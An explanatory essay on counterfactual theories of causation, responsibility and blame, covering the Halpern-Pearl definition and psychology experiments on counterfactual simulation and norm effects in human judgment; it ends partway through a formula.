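# Counterfactual reasoning in human moral judgment and its use in machine ethics

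## What does it mean to judge someone by what would have happened otherwise?

Counterfactual reasoning is reasoning about what would have happened if something had been different. People use it to plan, to learn from mistakes and to explain accidents. They also use it in moral judgment. For example, a driver who ran a red light seems more to blame for a collision if stopping would have prevented it. Philosophers since David Hume have tried to define causation in these terms, and courts in the English-speaking world apply a version of the idea when they decide whether a defendant caused an injury. Since about 2000, computer scientists have turned it into formulas that a program can evaluate, which gave it a place in machine ethics, the field that tries to build machines whose conduct or advice meets moral standards. A machine cannot observe what would have happened, but it can compute an answer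 from an explicit model of how events depend on one another.

A doctor gives a drug to a patient with high blood pressure, unaware that it has a side effect that is deadly for people with that condition, and the patient dies. *Responsibility and Blame*, by the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, uses this case to distinguish notions that people conflate in everyday speech. The treatment caused the death, and the doctor may well bear full responsibility for it, since nothing else about the situation had to change for the patient's survival to depend on the treatment. Blame depends on what the doctor knew or should have known, and courts often care more about the latter. Whether the drug harmed the patient is less clear if the untreated illness would have killed the patient the same afternoon.

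Judging someone by what would have happened otherwise can mean asking who caused the outcome, who is responsible for it, who is to blame, or whether anyone was harmed. Each question compares what happened with something that didn't, but the comparisons differ. Cause depends on what would have happened without the act, and responsibility on how much else would have had to change before the act made the difference. Blame depends on what the agent could have expected, and harm on how the victim would otherwise have fared. Chockler and Halpern point out that their notions ignore intentions and alternative actions, both of which are necessary for a moral verdict. They write that nobody doubts Truman was partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that to decide whether he acted wrongly one must also consider what else he could have done and how that would have turned out.

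### The but-for test

The usual accounts of responsibility and blame build on causation. Under the but-for test, an event counts as a cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. Hume wrote down a version in 1748, and the philosopher David Lewis built a full theory of causation around the idea in 1973, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001). In tort and criminal law, it is the dominant explicit test of what lawyers call cause in fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* explains that the test is appealing because it seems to isolate whether the defendant made a difference to how the world went, which people care about when they assign responsibility. The doctor's treatment easily passes the test, because the patient would have lived without the drug.

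The test is hard to apply. In one of the encyclopedia's legal examples, someone negligently destroys the life preserver on a tug, and a crewman later falls overboard and drowns. The life preserver could have saved him only if somebody had thought of it, thrown it in time and got it near enough for him to reach. Courts rarely have evidence about such things. The test is also vague in a way that no evidence could fix, because it doesn't specify what would have happened in place of the negligent act. The life preserver might have been hanging on its hook, or the heavy seas might already have wrecked it.

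### Two arsonists and their equations

A structural causal model addresses the vagueness but not the missing evidence. It consists of a set of variables and, for each variable the modeller wants to explain, an equation that determines its value from the values of others. Background conditions are variables without equations. A context assigns a value to every background variable, and together with the equations it determines the values of all the other variables.

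Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, give an example with two arsonists, each of whom drops a lit match in a different part of a dry forest. Let A = 1 if the first arsonist drops his match and 0 if he does not, let B do the same for the second, and let F = 1 if the forest burns down. The background variables u₁ and u₂ stand for whatever moves each man to act. The equations for the arsonists are simply

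A = u₁ and B = u₂.

For the forest there are two possibilities. If it takes both matches to burn it down, the structure is conjunctive, and the equation is

F = min(A, B).

If one match is enough, the structure is disjunctive, and the equation is

F = max(A, B).

| Who drops a match | Conjunctive, F = min(A, B) | Disjunctive, F = max(A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Forest burns | Forest burns |
| Only one | Forest survives | Forest burns |
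| Neither | Forest survives | Forest survives |

A diagram with arrows from A and B to F would look identical for both structures. The whole difference lies in the last equation.

Suppose both men dropped their matches, and we want to know what would have happened if the first had kept his in his pocket. We use an intervention, written A ← 0, which replaces the equation A = u₁ with A = 0 and leaves every other equation alone, and then solve again. The second man still drops his match, so B = 1. In the conjunctive forest F = min(0, 1) = 0 and the trees survive, while in the disjunctive forest F = max(0, 1) = 1 and they burn anyway. The equals sign here works like an assignment in a programming language, so changing F does not change A or B. If a cloudburst saves the forest (F ← 0), both men have still dropped their matches.

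This can look circular, since the model already contains causal knowledge. Halpern and Pearl reply that this knowledge is general, such as that lightning can start forest fires, while the question is about what caused one particular fire. Philosophers make the same distinction between type causation ("smoking causes lung cancer") and actual causation ("David's thirty years of smoking caused his cancer"). Praise and blame for something already done depend on actual causation.

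### Where the but-for test fails

The but-for test works in the conjunctive forest, where removing either match would have prevented the fire, so both arsonists are causes. In the disjunctive forest, removing either match alone would not have prevented the fire, so the test wrongly implies that neither man caused it. This is a case of overdetermination, in which two or more events occur that are each enough for the outcome. Lewis thought that such cases elicit no clear judgment and so make poor tests of a theory. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Anglo-American law universally holds two culpable people liable when each did enough to bring about the harm.

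Preemption is the more awkward failure of the but-for test. In the standard example, from the philosopher Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, and Billy's, equally well aimed, flies through the space where the bottle stood. Almost everyone wants to say that Suzy's throw caused the bottle to break and Billy's didn't. But if Suzy hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so her throw fails the test just as his does. The test also yields no cause when one fire burns down a house minutes before a second would have reached it.

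Describing the outcome more precisely handles this case but counts too many things as causes. Without Suzy, the bottle would have shattered a moment later and from a different rock, so the exact time and manner of the shattering depend on her. But Lewis imagined a poison that kills more slowly on a full stomach. If the exact time and manner of death are part of the outcome, then eating dinner was a cause of the victim's death.

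Lewis tried early on to repair his account by looking for a chain of events, each depending on the one before. This works for an assassin whose partner holds his fire when he sees her shoot. By the time her bullet is in the air, the partner has given up, so the death depends on the bullet. The repair does not work for Suzy, because even when her rock is in mid-flight, Billy's is too, so the shattering does not depend on hers.

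### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Halpern and Pearl kept the but-for idea but changed the circumstances in which it is applied. An outcome may not depend on its cause as things stand, yet depend on it once some other part of the situation is held fixed. It is difficult to decide what may be held fixed, and where. They published their first definition in 2001 and a corrected one in 2005. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) then proposed a simpler and stricter rule, which is still in use. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) applies it to the diagrams engineers use to trace a system's failure back to its parts.

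M is the model, u is the context, φ is the outcome and X = x is the candidate cause, where X may be one or more variables. The expression (M, u) ⊨ φ means that φ is true in the solution to M's equations in context u, and square brackets enclose interventions. X = x is an actual cause of φ if three conditions hold.

- AC1: (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ. The candidate cause and the outcome both happened.
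- AC2: there is a set of variables W, with actual values w in (M, u), and some other value x′ for X, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ. If X had been different, and the variables in W had kept the values they really had, the outcome would not have happened.
- AC3: X is minimal. No smaller part of X satisfies AC1 and AC2. Without this condition, dropping a match and sneezing would count as a cause of the fire.

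The set W may be empty. In that case AC2 is the but-for test, so any single event that passes the but-for test is an actual cause under this definition.

To apply it to the bottle, the model needs five variables. ST and BT record whether Suzy and Billy throw, SH and BH whether each one's rock hits the intact bottle, and BS whether the bottle shatters. The equations are

SH = ST,

BH = min(BT, 1 − SH),

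BS = max(SH, BH).

The middle equation represents the story's timing by letting Billy's rock hit only if he throws and Suzy's has not already hit. In the actual context both children throw, so ST = 1, BT = 1, SH = 1, BH = 0 and BS = 1.

Suzy threw and the bottle shattered, so AC1 holds. If we set ST to 0 and change nothing else, SH becomes 0, which lets BH become 1, and the bottle still shatters, so the but-for test fails, as before. But suppose we put BH in W and hold it at its actual value, 0. With ST = 0, SH is 0 and BS = max(0, 0) = 0, so the bottle stays whole and AC2 holds. AC3 also holds, because ST is a single variable and there is nothing to remove, so Suzy's throw is a cause.

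Billy's throw does not count as a cause. If BT is set to 0, Suzy's rock still hits and the bottle still shatters. Holding ST, SH or BH at their actual values doesn't change that, so no choice of W works. Billy's throw also doesn't count as part of a cause through the pair "Suzy throws and Billy throws". The bottle would survive if neither of them threw, but Suzy's throw already passes on its own, so the pair fails AC3.

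Halpern holds BH (whether Billy's rock hits) fixed at 0 because of how people explain the case. Asked why Suzy broke the bottle and Billy did not, they answer that her rock hit it and his didn't. The definition allows only facts about what actually happened to be held fixed, and this is one of them. The result is an odd scene in which Suzy does not throw, Billy throws with perfect aim at a standing bottle, and his rock fails to hit it. Chockler and Halpern noticed that this combination contradicts the story's assumption that Billy is accurate, and raised the possibility of disallowing it. It is best to read the scene as a way to isolate the causal path from Suzy's throw to the broken glass, with the backup switched off, and not as a prediction of what would have happened if she hadn't thrown.

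The earlier versions allowed W to take values it never had. One could imagine that Billy did not throw, which is more natural, but an extra condition was needed to limit this freedom, and the original condition was too weak. Mark Hopkins and Pearl showed this with a counterexample. One man loads a gun for a second man, who does not fire it. A third man loads and fires his own gun, and a prisoner dies. Under the 2001 definition, the first man's loading was a cause of the death, because the death would depend on it if the second man had fired and the third had not. The 2005 version rules this out with a stronger condition. The 2015 version needs no extra condition, because the second man never fired and the definition does not allow us to imagine that he did.

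Which events count as causes under the definition depends on the model. If the model leaves out SH and BH and sets BS = max(ST, BT), the bottle example has the same structure as the disjunctive forest example, and nothing in it distinguishes the two children. Halpern (2014) concludes in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* that arguing for one event over its rival as the cause requires a variable that would have had a different value if the rival had been the cause. He observes that lawyers already argue this way when they show that the fatal bullet entered from the left. Halpern and Pearl consider the dependence on a model a virtue because it turns the dispute into one about which model fits the facts. But two people who agree on the definition can still disagree about who caused what if they use different models.

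In the disjunctive forest, preventing the fire requires removing both matches, so its cause is the pair, A = 1 and B = 1 together, and each arsonist's act is only part of a cause. In the conjunctive forest, each act is a cause. *What Caused What?* (2017) objects that this arguably reverses the logic of the two cases, because a match that could have burned the forest alone counts as only part of a cause. Halpern sees some merit in a definition that can distinguish the two structures, and remarks that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes in his sense. The label matters little for blame, provided that being part of a cause is enough to make someone answerable.

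Halpern knows of no way to argue convincingly that any definition of causation is the right one, so he settles for showing that his is useful. Rival definitions, including a recent one in Beckers's *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025), also start from the idea that a cause makes a difference once backup causes are accounted for.

### Omissions, and two kinds of norm

Nothing in the definition requires a cause to be a deed. An omission is a variable with the value 0, and it can pass AC2 like anything else. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, describe a homeowner who goes on holiday in hot weather. The neighbour does not water her flowers, and they die. With H for heat, W for watering and D for the death of the flowers, the equation is

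D = H × (1 − W),

and in fact H = 1, W = 0 and D = 1. Cool the weather and the flowers live; have the neighbour water them and they live. The heat and the omission are both but-for causes.

The problem is that many other omissions also qualify as causes, such as the Queen's failure to water the flowers. In Halpern's hospital version, a doctor forgets to treat a patient on Monday and the patient is still ill on Tuesday. Any of the 99 other doctors in the building could have given the medicine. If the model includes them all, all 100 failures to treat are causes.

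Philosophers disagree about whether omissions are causes. Helen Beebee and Michael Moore deny that they cause anything. Lewis and Jonathan Schaffer accept them as genuine causes, which implies that the Queen's failure to water someone's flowers is a cause of the flowers' death. Phil Dowe and Hall give omissions a secondary status. Sarah McGrath thinks it depends on whether the person had a duty to act, so a neighbour's failure to water the flowers caused their death only if the neighbour had promised to water them. Anglo-American law on liability is closest to McGrath's view. People are usually not liable for failing to prevent a harm they could have prevented, unless they had a special status, had undertaken to help or had created the danger.

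Halpern and Hitchcock think that all four positions can share the same equation and differ about what is normal. They rank possible worlds by normality and tighten AC2 so that an imagined world counts only if it is at least as normal as the actual one. They worked with the 2005 definition, but Halpern says that the extension carries over unchanged to his later one. To judge the neighbour's omission, we consider the world where the weather is hot and he waters the flowers. If he had promised to water them, that world is more normal than the actual one, so his omission is a cause. A world where the Queen waters them is far less normal than the actual one, so it does not count.

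"Normal" here can refer to a norm of frequency, which is what usually happens, or a norm of conduct, which is what ought to happen. Norms of conduct may come from morality, law or institutional policy. Halpern and Hitchcock also include norms of proper functioning, such as how a heart or a car engine is meant to work. People easily confuse what is usual with what ought to be. Halpern and Hitchcock note that less than a century ago, schools forced left-handed children to write with their right hands, as though everyone should do what most people do. Experiments have found that norms influence people's judgments about what caused what, so a theory of those judgments needs to account for norms.

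It is debatable whether a theory of causation should rank possibilities by how normal they are, because two people with different moral views could then disagree about what caused a death while agreeing on every physical fact. Halpern and Hitchcock accept this. They argue that the equations in a causal model are objective, because one could in principle test them by intervening, but that values belong in judgments of actual causation, a specialised notion that people use to attribute responsibility after the event. Halpern also raises a more practical worry, that a modeller who is free to choose the ranking can make any causal claim false by ranking the relevant alternatives below what actually happened. He answers that the choice is open to criticism, and that statutes, contracts and the standard of the reasonable person often constrain it.

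The two kinds of norm can also conflict. Suppose the neighbour promised to water the flowers, but everyone knows that he never keeps such promises. His failure was then normal by the norm of frequency but not by the norm of conduct. Halpern and Hitchcock suspect that he is no less culpable for being unreliable, but that people would see him as somewhat less of a cause and shift part of the causal responsibility to the homeowner for choosing him. A modeller who uses a single ranking of worlds has to balance the two norms before the analysis begins. *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic* (2015) criticises the single ranking and proposes ordinary probabilities for frequency, with a separate representation for norms of conduct. A modeller could then record both that the neighbour was unlikely to water the flowers and that he had promised to.

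## Do people simulate alternatives when they assign responsibility?

A structural causal model lets us work out on paper whether Suzy broke the bottle, but people who watch her throw can answer at once without equations. Some psychologists think they do this by counterfactual simulation, in which they imagine the scene with something changed and see how it turns out. Tobias Gerstenberg and colleagues implemented this idea in a computer program, the counterfactual simulation model, to compare its answers with people's. They first applied it to colliding balls, where no question of blame arises, and later to agents who help or obstruct each other.

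### Two balls and a gate

Ball B rolls across a table towards a gate in a wall. Ball A hits B on the way, and B goes through the gate. Gerstenberg (2024), in *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition*, explains how the model determines whether A caused B to go through.

The simulation starts from a mental model of the scene, which includes where the walls and the gate are, how the balls moved and roughly what happens when balls collide. The researchers represent this knowledge with a physics engine, the kind of software that makes objects in computer games move realistically. The program then makes an intervention, which here means removing ball A and leaving everything else as it was, and runs the scene forward. People can't be sure where B would have gone, so the program adds small random changes to B's movement from the moment when the balls actually collided, and repeats the run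 many times. If B misses the gate in three runs out of four, the model's probability that A caused B to go through is 75%.

Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues (2021), in *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments for physical events*, write this as

P(C → e) = P(e′ ≠ e | S, remove(C)).

C is the candidate cause, e the actual outcome, e′ the outcome in the simulation and S everything that happened in the actual scene. The right-hand side is the probability that the outcome would have been different with C removed. Without the random noise, this probability could only be 0 or 1, and the formula would be the but-for test. The noise makes causation a matter of degree, so the probability is intermediate when it is hard to tell whether B would have gone in anyway.

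Like the but-for test, the formula handles overdetermination poorly. If two balls strike a stationary third ball at the same moment, each hard enough to send it through the gate, the third ball still goes through when either one is removed. Gerstenberg and colleagues therefore add other comparisons. To test whether a ball affected how the outcome came about, they shift its starting position slightly and check whether the third ball would have gone through at a different time or place. They also remove the other candidate cause and check whether the ball would have made a difference on its own. Each of the two balls scores about 0.01 on the original test and close to 1 on both of these. The full model is a weighted sum of such scores, with weights fitted to people's ratings.

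In the simplest experiment, one group of people watched 18 clips and rated to what extent A had caused B to go through the gate or prevented it from doing so. A second group watched the same clips and rated what B would have done without A. The two groups' average ratings for each clip correlated at r = 0.96, where 1 would mean that one group's averages perfectly predict the other's.

That result alone doesn't establish that people care about what would have happened. The clips also differed in what did happen, and a rival theory could explain the result from that difference alone. In Phillip Wolff's force dynamics model, causal words stand for patterns of force. A fan causes a toy boat to hit a buoy if the boat was heading elsewhere and the fan pushed it there. If the boat was already heading for the buoy, the fan only enabled the hit. To test the theories against each other, Gerstenberg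 and colleagues made pairs of clips in which the balls collide in exactly the same way. In one pair, both clips show A knocking B away from the gate. In the first clip, B would have gone through without A, while in the second, something would have blocked it anyway. People judged that A prevented B from going through in the first clip but not in the second. The forces were identical, so a theory based only on forces cannot explain the difference.

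Older experiments gave more mixed results. David Mandel found that people who think about how to undo an outcome pick out events that were necessary for it, while people who say what caused it pick out events that were sufficient. Gerstenberg and colleagues reply that sufficiency is itself counterfactual, since it concerns what would have happened without the other causes. This is a fair reply, but a theory with several counterfactual tests and adjustable weights can fit more patterns of judgment than the but-for test can, so it is harder to refute.

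### Following people's eyes

The main objection to this kind of evidence is that matching ratings do not show that simulation produces the judgment. People might judge causes without simulating alternatives and still give answers that match other people's counterfactual judgments. *Eye-tracking causality* (Gerstenberg, Peterson and colleagues, 2017) looked for traces of the simulation itself.

The researchers showed the 18 clips to three groups of ten people. The counterfactual group judged whether ball B would have gone through the gate without ball A, and the causal group judged whether A had caused or prevented the outcome. The outcome group judged only what happened, for example whether B had gone through the middle of the gate. An eye tracker recorded where each rapid eye movement landed before the balls collided. The researchers counted a movement as counterfactual if it landed close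 to the path B would have taken without A. These made up 22% of eye movements in the counterfactual group, 6% in the outcome group and 23% in the causal group, although nobody had asked the causal group to imagine anything.

The looks also varied as one would expect if people used them to reach a judgment. People looked along B's imaginary path more often when it was unclear whether B would have gone in. Within the causal group, the model fitted the ratings better for people who made more of these looks (r = 0.79). That correlation is imprecise because it comes from only ten people, but it links the looks to the judgments, which the ratings alone could not do.

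The researchers acknowledge that people who look ahead along B's path before the collision are, strictly speaking, forecasting rather than thinking counterfactually, because the collision has not happened yet. The researchers answer that participants knew which question was coming and were collecting the comparison they would need. Krasich, O'Neill and De Brigard (2022), in *Eye-tracking mental simulation during retrospective causal reasoning*, were not fully satisfied, because people who watch a moving object may simply extrapolate its motion.

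They therefore removed the moving objects. 41 people played a simple game as either the shooter or the goalkeeper. Each player chose to move left or right, watched a clip of the result and then looked at a blank screen. They were prompted to remember what had happened, imagine having moved the other way, or think about how their move had caused the result, and didn't know beforehand which prompt they would get. When shooters thought about causes, they looked more at where the ball and goalkeeper would have gone in the imagined alternative than when they only remembered. They can't have been tracking anything, because the screen was blank. Goalkeepers showed no clear effect, perhaps because the experiment was too small to detect it.

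The instructions in the blank-screen test encouraged everyone to form a visual image, so the shooters' looks may not have been spontaneous. The looks in the earlier experiment were spontaneous but may have been forecasts, which the shooters' looks could not have been because they came after the event. Since each experiment addresses the other's weakness, together they are good evidence that people simulate alternatives when they judge what caused a simple physical event, though neither involved moral responsibility.

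### Helping and hindering

Judgments about people also depend on what they were trying to do. A small child may want to help with the shopping but only slow the parent down. In *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*, Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg (2026) present a model that infers both what an agent intended and whether the agent made a difference.

The scenes take place on a grid. A red agent has a limited number of steps to reach a star and can't move the boxes on the grid. A blue agent, which wants either to help or to hinder red, can move a box once per scene. The two take turns.

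The model infers blue's intention by inverse planning, working backwards from actions to the goal that would explain them. Blue's reward is red's reward multiplied by a number, so blue benefits from red's success if the number is positive and from red's failure if it is negative. For each number, the model can compute which moves would serve blue best. It starts by treating all the candidate numbers as equally probable, and after each move it uses Bayes' rule to shift probability towards those under which the move made sense. When blue pulls a box out of red's way, the probability that blue is helping rises.

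To find out whether blue made a difference, the program removes blue from the grid and runs red again. At each step the simulated red has some probability of repeating what the actual red did. Once it departs from the actual path, it makes for the star as well as it can in a world without blue, with some randomness in its choices. The proportion of runs that end differently from the actual scene is the counterfactual score. A linear regression combines the two parts:

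Responsibility = α + β₁ × Intention + β₂ × Counterfactual.

Intention is here the degree to which blue meant the outcome to happen, and the researchers fit α, β₁ and β₂ to people's ratings.

In Experiment 1, 200 people watched 30 scenes. Each of four groups of 50 answered one question about every scene: what blue intended, whether red would have succeeded without blue, how much effort blue made, or how responsible blue was for the result. The program's scores closely matched people's answers about intention (r = 0.93) and about what would have happened (r = 0.97). The regression, however, used people's average answers to those questions, rather than the program's scores, to predict the responsibility ratings. In two of the scenes, blue deliberately blocks red and red fails. People held blue more responsible in the scene where red would otherwise have reached the star than in the one where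 red would have failed anyway.

Experiment 2 had 150 participants and 24 scenes, and used more sophisticated agents. Red now watched blue and planned around what blue seemed to intend, for instance by waiting for help. Blue could exploit this. In one scene, blue picks up a box as if to clear the way, then leaves it where it was, so red has to turn back and runs out of time. Blue hinders red by changing what red believes, without changing anything on the grid.

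| What the regression used | Correlation with responsibility ratings, Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intention alone | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Counterfactual alone | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Both | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Visible features only | 0.65 | 0.50 |

In Experiment 1, intention had a larger fitted weight than the counterfactual, 0.69 compared with 0.25. Adding the counterfactual raised the correlation by only 0.03, but the improvement was reliable when the researchers tested how well each regression would predict ratings that were not used to fit it. In Experiment 2, the counterfactual had the larger weight, 0.55 compared with 0.38 for intention. The balance between the two evidently depends on the scenes people are judging, so a machine that used fixed weights would get some kinds of cases wrong.

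Participants also differed in how they assigned responsibility. The combined regression best described 30 of the 50 people who rated responsibility in Experiment 1. In Experiment 2, it best described the group as a whole but only 14 of the 50 individuals. About 20 of the others were better described by the counterfactual alone, and about 15 by intention alone. Wu and colleagues suggest that people were less certain about the second set of scenes, since their answers about intentions and alternatives were closer to the middle of the scale, and that different people then relied on different cues.

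People might judge responsibility from what they can see, without simulating anything. Wu and colleagues tested this possibility with a heuristic model (the last row of the table), a regression on whether red succeeded, how many steps each agent took and how far the boxes moved. It did much worse than the combined regression. Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues had also found that their ball model outperformed a heuristic based on what actually happened. These comparisons count against crude shortcuts but don't rule out better ones. None of the four features in the grid world records whether a box ended up in red's way, while the combined regression used other people's answers about what would have happened. Wu and colleagues also didn't track eye movements, so the evidence that people simulate agents' choices is less direct than the evidence that they simulate the paths of balls.

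Experiment 3 measured how much responsibility people assign to the agent who is helped or hindered. Two agents, red and blue, met twice on the same grid, and red always failed the second time. In half the cases, blue cleared the way in the first round and red succeeded, but in the second round red ignored the same help and took another route. In the other half, blue blocked red the same way both times. Fifty participants saw both rounds and 50 saw only the second. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants who saw only the second round gave red an average responsibility of 44.0, while those who saw both gave red 72.7. Blue's average was 59.5 among those who saw only the second round and 49.9 among those who saw both.

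Wu and colleagues predicted the ratings for red by changing red's belief and leaving blue in place. They simulated whether red would have succeeded if it had learned the right lesson from the first round. The predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.79, lower than the 0.98 for blue. The researchers connect this to victim blaming, in which people dwell on what the victim could have done differently. They were puzzled that people who saw blue hinder red twice were more divided about blue's intentions than people who saw it happen only once.

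### What if someone else had been there?

The simulation removes Blue from the grid without replacing it, but outside the laboratory someone else often takes the absent person's place. People use this to excuse themselves, saying that if they don't do it, someone else will. Armin Falk and Nora Szech found that more people would let a mouse be killed for money when they traded in a market than when they decided alone. *If not me, then who?* (Wu and Gerstenberg, 2024) presents a version of the simulation model in which a replacement may step in.

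In their task, a village builds ships, and each ship needs one carpenter, one blacksmith and one tailor. To judge how responsible a carpenter is for a finished ship, the model supposes that this carpenter had said no. The village then asks the other carpenters one by one, and the ship fails only if all of them refuse. If carpenter i would have agreed with probability pᵢ, the chance of finding a replacement is

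replaceability = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

The original carpenter is less responsible when replaceability is higher. If each substitute has an even chance of agreeing, replaceability is 0.5 with one substitute, 0.75 with two and 0.875 with three, so the first substitute makes the largest difference.

The ratings followed this curve. In the first experiment, 50 people rated craftspeople and another 50 rated gears in a machine with spare parts. The correlations between predictions and average ratings were 0.99 for people and 0.96 for gears, though the differences in responsibility were fairly small. The replacement model best described 32 of the 50 who rated people and 37 of the 50 who rated gears. Most of the others fitted a model that leaves out replacements and makes all equal contributors equally responsible. One of them explained that a ship needs all three trades, regardless of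 how many people were available.

The high correlations are weaker evidence for simulation than they look. Wu and Gerstenberg chose the value of p that best fitted the ratings, and they point out that a simpler rule, on which responsibility shrinks as the group grows, also predicts a decline. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility predicts one too, because each extra substitute is one more thing that would have to change before the carpenter became pivotal. To separate these explanations, Wu and Gerstenberg varied both the number of substitutes and how busy each one was in their second experiment. Across all three experiments, the replacement model explained the ratings better than alternatives that used only features of what actually happened.

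When people assign responsibility, they can imagine that someone was absent (removal), that a colleague stood in (replacement), or that a "reasonable person" faced the same decision, as jurors sometimes have to do. Each alternative can lead to a different verdict on the same facts, and how people choose between them is not settled. Wu and Gerstenberg's task made replacement the obvious alternative, and Wu and colleagues assumed removal in their model.

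### What someone could have found out

A doctor who gives a drug without knowing it has a fatal side effect would have acted differently with better information. Whether people hold such a person responsible seems to depend on why they lacked the information. In *The importance of epistemic intentions in ascription of responsibility*, Kovacevic, Bonalumi and Heintz (2024) tested this with short stories. In one, Rose parks in a space reserved for people with disabilities, and a man misses his weekly therapy because he can't park anywhere.

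The first study compared three versions of each story. In Rose's case, either somebody had moved the sign and she had no way of knowing, or she saw a sign and didn't stop to read it, or she read it and parked anyway. People held her much less responsible if she couldn't have known, but made no significant distinction between ignoring the sign and reading it. Kovacevic and colleagues think people look for an alternative in which somebody with minimal concern for others would have avoided the harm. If Rose had cared enough to read the sign, she would have parked elsewhere, but caring more would not have helped if the sign had been moved.

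Further studies support this account in part. People held agents who didn't want to know most responsible, agents who wanted to check but couldn't less responsible, and agents who checked but received wrong information least responsible. The more an agent seemed to care about finding out, the less responsible people held them (a correlation of −0.68). People were also more lenient when the information would have taken time and effort to get.

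In the last study, Kovacevic and colleagues expected people to be harsher on an agent who thought harm was likely and didn't check than on one who thought it very unlikely, but the difference was not statistically significant. They suggest that the stakes in the stories may have been high enough for people to expect a check regardless, or that people didn't regard the unlikely harms as very unlikely. The result still poses a difficulty for calculating responsibility from the agent's own probabilities. The wording of the question may also matter, since an earlier experiment that asked about culpability did find people harsher on agents who knew than on agents who had avoided knowing.

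Written stories like these are poor evidence for simulation, because mentioning an unread sign more or less tells the reader the alternative. This is one reason Gerstenberg and colleagues prefer animations, in which people have to work out for themselves what would have happened.

### Changing what people imagine

If imagined alternatives help produce moral judgments, changing what people imagine should change their judgments even when the facts stay the same. *Imaginative Thought* (Byrne, 2026) describes experiments that test this. People read, for example, about an airline passenger who insists that the crew move a Muslim passenger to another seat. They typically rated such acts at about 5 to 10 on a scale of moral acceptability from 0 to 100. The researchers then asked them to complete the sentence "it would be morally acceptable if…". Some wrote that the Muslim passenger had been rude,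 others that he had been behaving suspiciously. When they rated the act again, the average was about 45 to 50.

The shift appeared even when people had only 20 seconds to read about the act and jot something down. It did not appear when they had to label the act, for example as racism, so repeating the question alone didn't cause it. But the second question asked people to rate the act under the circumstances they had just imagined. Someone can find it acceptable to move a passenger for being rude without thinking any better of moving one for being Muslim. The experiment shows how quickly people can think of excuses and how much those excuses affect their ratings, but it is less clear that anybody changed their mind about the original act.

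Other experiments deal more directly with blame for a particular outcome. Byrne reports that once people imagine how a harmful act that happened to do no damage could have done some, they blame the person who did it as much as someone whose identical act did cause damage. *Counterfactual thinking in moral judgment* (Migliore, Curcio and colleagues, 2014) cites work by Nyla Branscombe and colleagues in which people's condemnation when judging a crime changed depending on whether they thought about how the assailant or the victim could have acted differently. Because the researchers directed what people thought about, they could show that it affected the judgment, which a correlation between ratings could not have shown.

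## Why does breaking a rule make someone seem more of a cause?

When nobody tells people which alternatives to consider, they seem to favour ones in which everyone did what they were supposed to do. This affects what they say caused an outcome as well as whom they blame.

The best-known demonstration is a story that the philosophers Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser published in 2008. A receptionist in a philosophy department keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors have to buy their own. In practice both groups take pens, although the receptionist keeps emailing the professors to remind them of the rule. One morning, an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen. Later that day the receptionist needs to write down an important message, but there are no pens left.

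Participants rated how much they agreed that Smith had caused the problem and that the assistant had. They agreed much more that Smith had caused it. Psychologists call this the norm effect, and researchers have since looked for it in language models.

A structural causal model gives the two pen-takers identical roles. The desk would still have had a pen on it if either of them had held back, so the structure is conjunctive and both acts pass the but-for test. Norms of frequency don't distinguish them either because, as *The good, the bad, and the timely* points out, both acts were equally typical and made the shortage more likely to the same extent. The difference is that Smith broke a rule.

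*Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) reviews several follow-ups. When the story let professors take pens too, people were less inclined to call Smith the cause. In another version, the professors always took pens against the rules, and the assistants never did although they were allowed to. People still tended to name the professor, so the rule affected their judgments more than how often each group took pens. In a further study, on abortion and euthanasia, people's judgments about what the person who performed the act had caused differed according to their moral views. Halpern and Hitchcock accepted that their theory allows this kind of disagreement.

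### Imagining that the rule was kept

On the counterfactual account, an event that violates a norm makes people imagine something normal happening instead. They readily imagine Smith leaving the pen on the desk, which would have let the receptionist take her message, but are less likely to imagine the assistant leaving a pen that she was entitled to take. There is some direct evidence for this, since people asked how a story could have gone differently tend to mention possibilities that are common or morally good.

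Halpern and Hitchcock's ranking of worlds already gives the right answer about Smith. *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation* (2019) explains that, in their theory, one event is more of a cause than another if the imagined world without the first is more normal than the imagined world without the second. Icard and colleagues replaced the ranking with probabilities, which let them derive predictions about cases nobody had tested.

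C is the candidate cause, A is the other contributing event and E is the outcome. All three happened. In this model, P(C) is the probability that someone thinking back over the case will imagine C happening. It is higher if C is common and also if C is permitted, so it can be low for a forbidden act that happens every day. The model then repeats the following steps many times.

1. Imagine C happening, with probability P(C), or not happening.
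2. If C does not happen, test whether it was necessary. Keep A as it really was and check whether E fails to occur.
3. If C happens, test whether it was sufficient. Let A vary according to its own probability, P(A), and check whether E still occurs.

The strength of C as a cause is the proportion of runs that pass their test. Over many runs this approaches

strength = (1 − P(C)) × necessity + P(C) × sufficiency.

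The two tests treat A differently because people seem to apply a different standard to each. An event can count as necessary by coincidence, but people want a sufficient cause to work even if circumstances had been slightly different.

In a conjunctive structure, E never occurs without C, so necessity is 1. With C in place, E occurs only if A does, so sufficiency is P(A). The formula becomes

strength = 1 − P(C) + P(C) × P(A).

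In a disjunctive structure, A is enough to bring about E, so the necessity of C is 0. C is also enough to bring about E, so its sufficiency is 1 and its strength is P(C).

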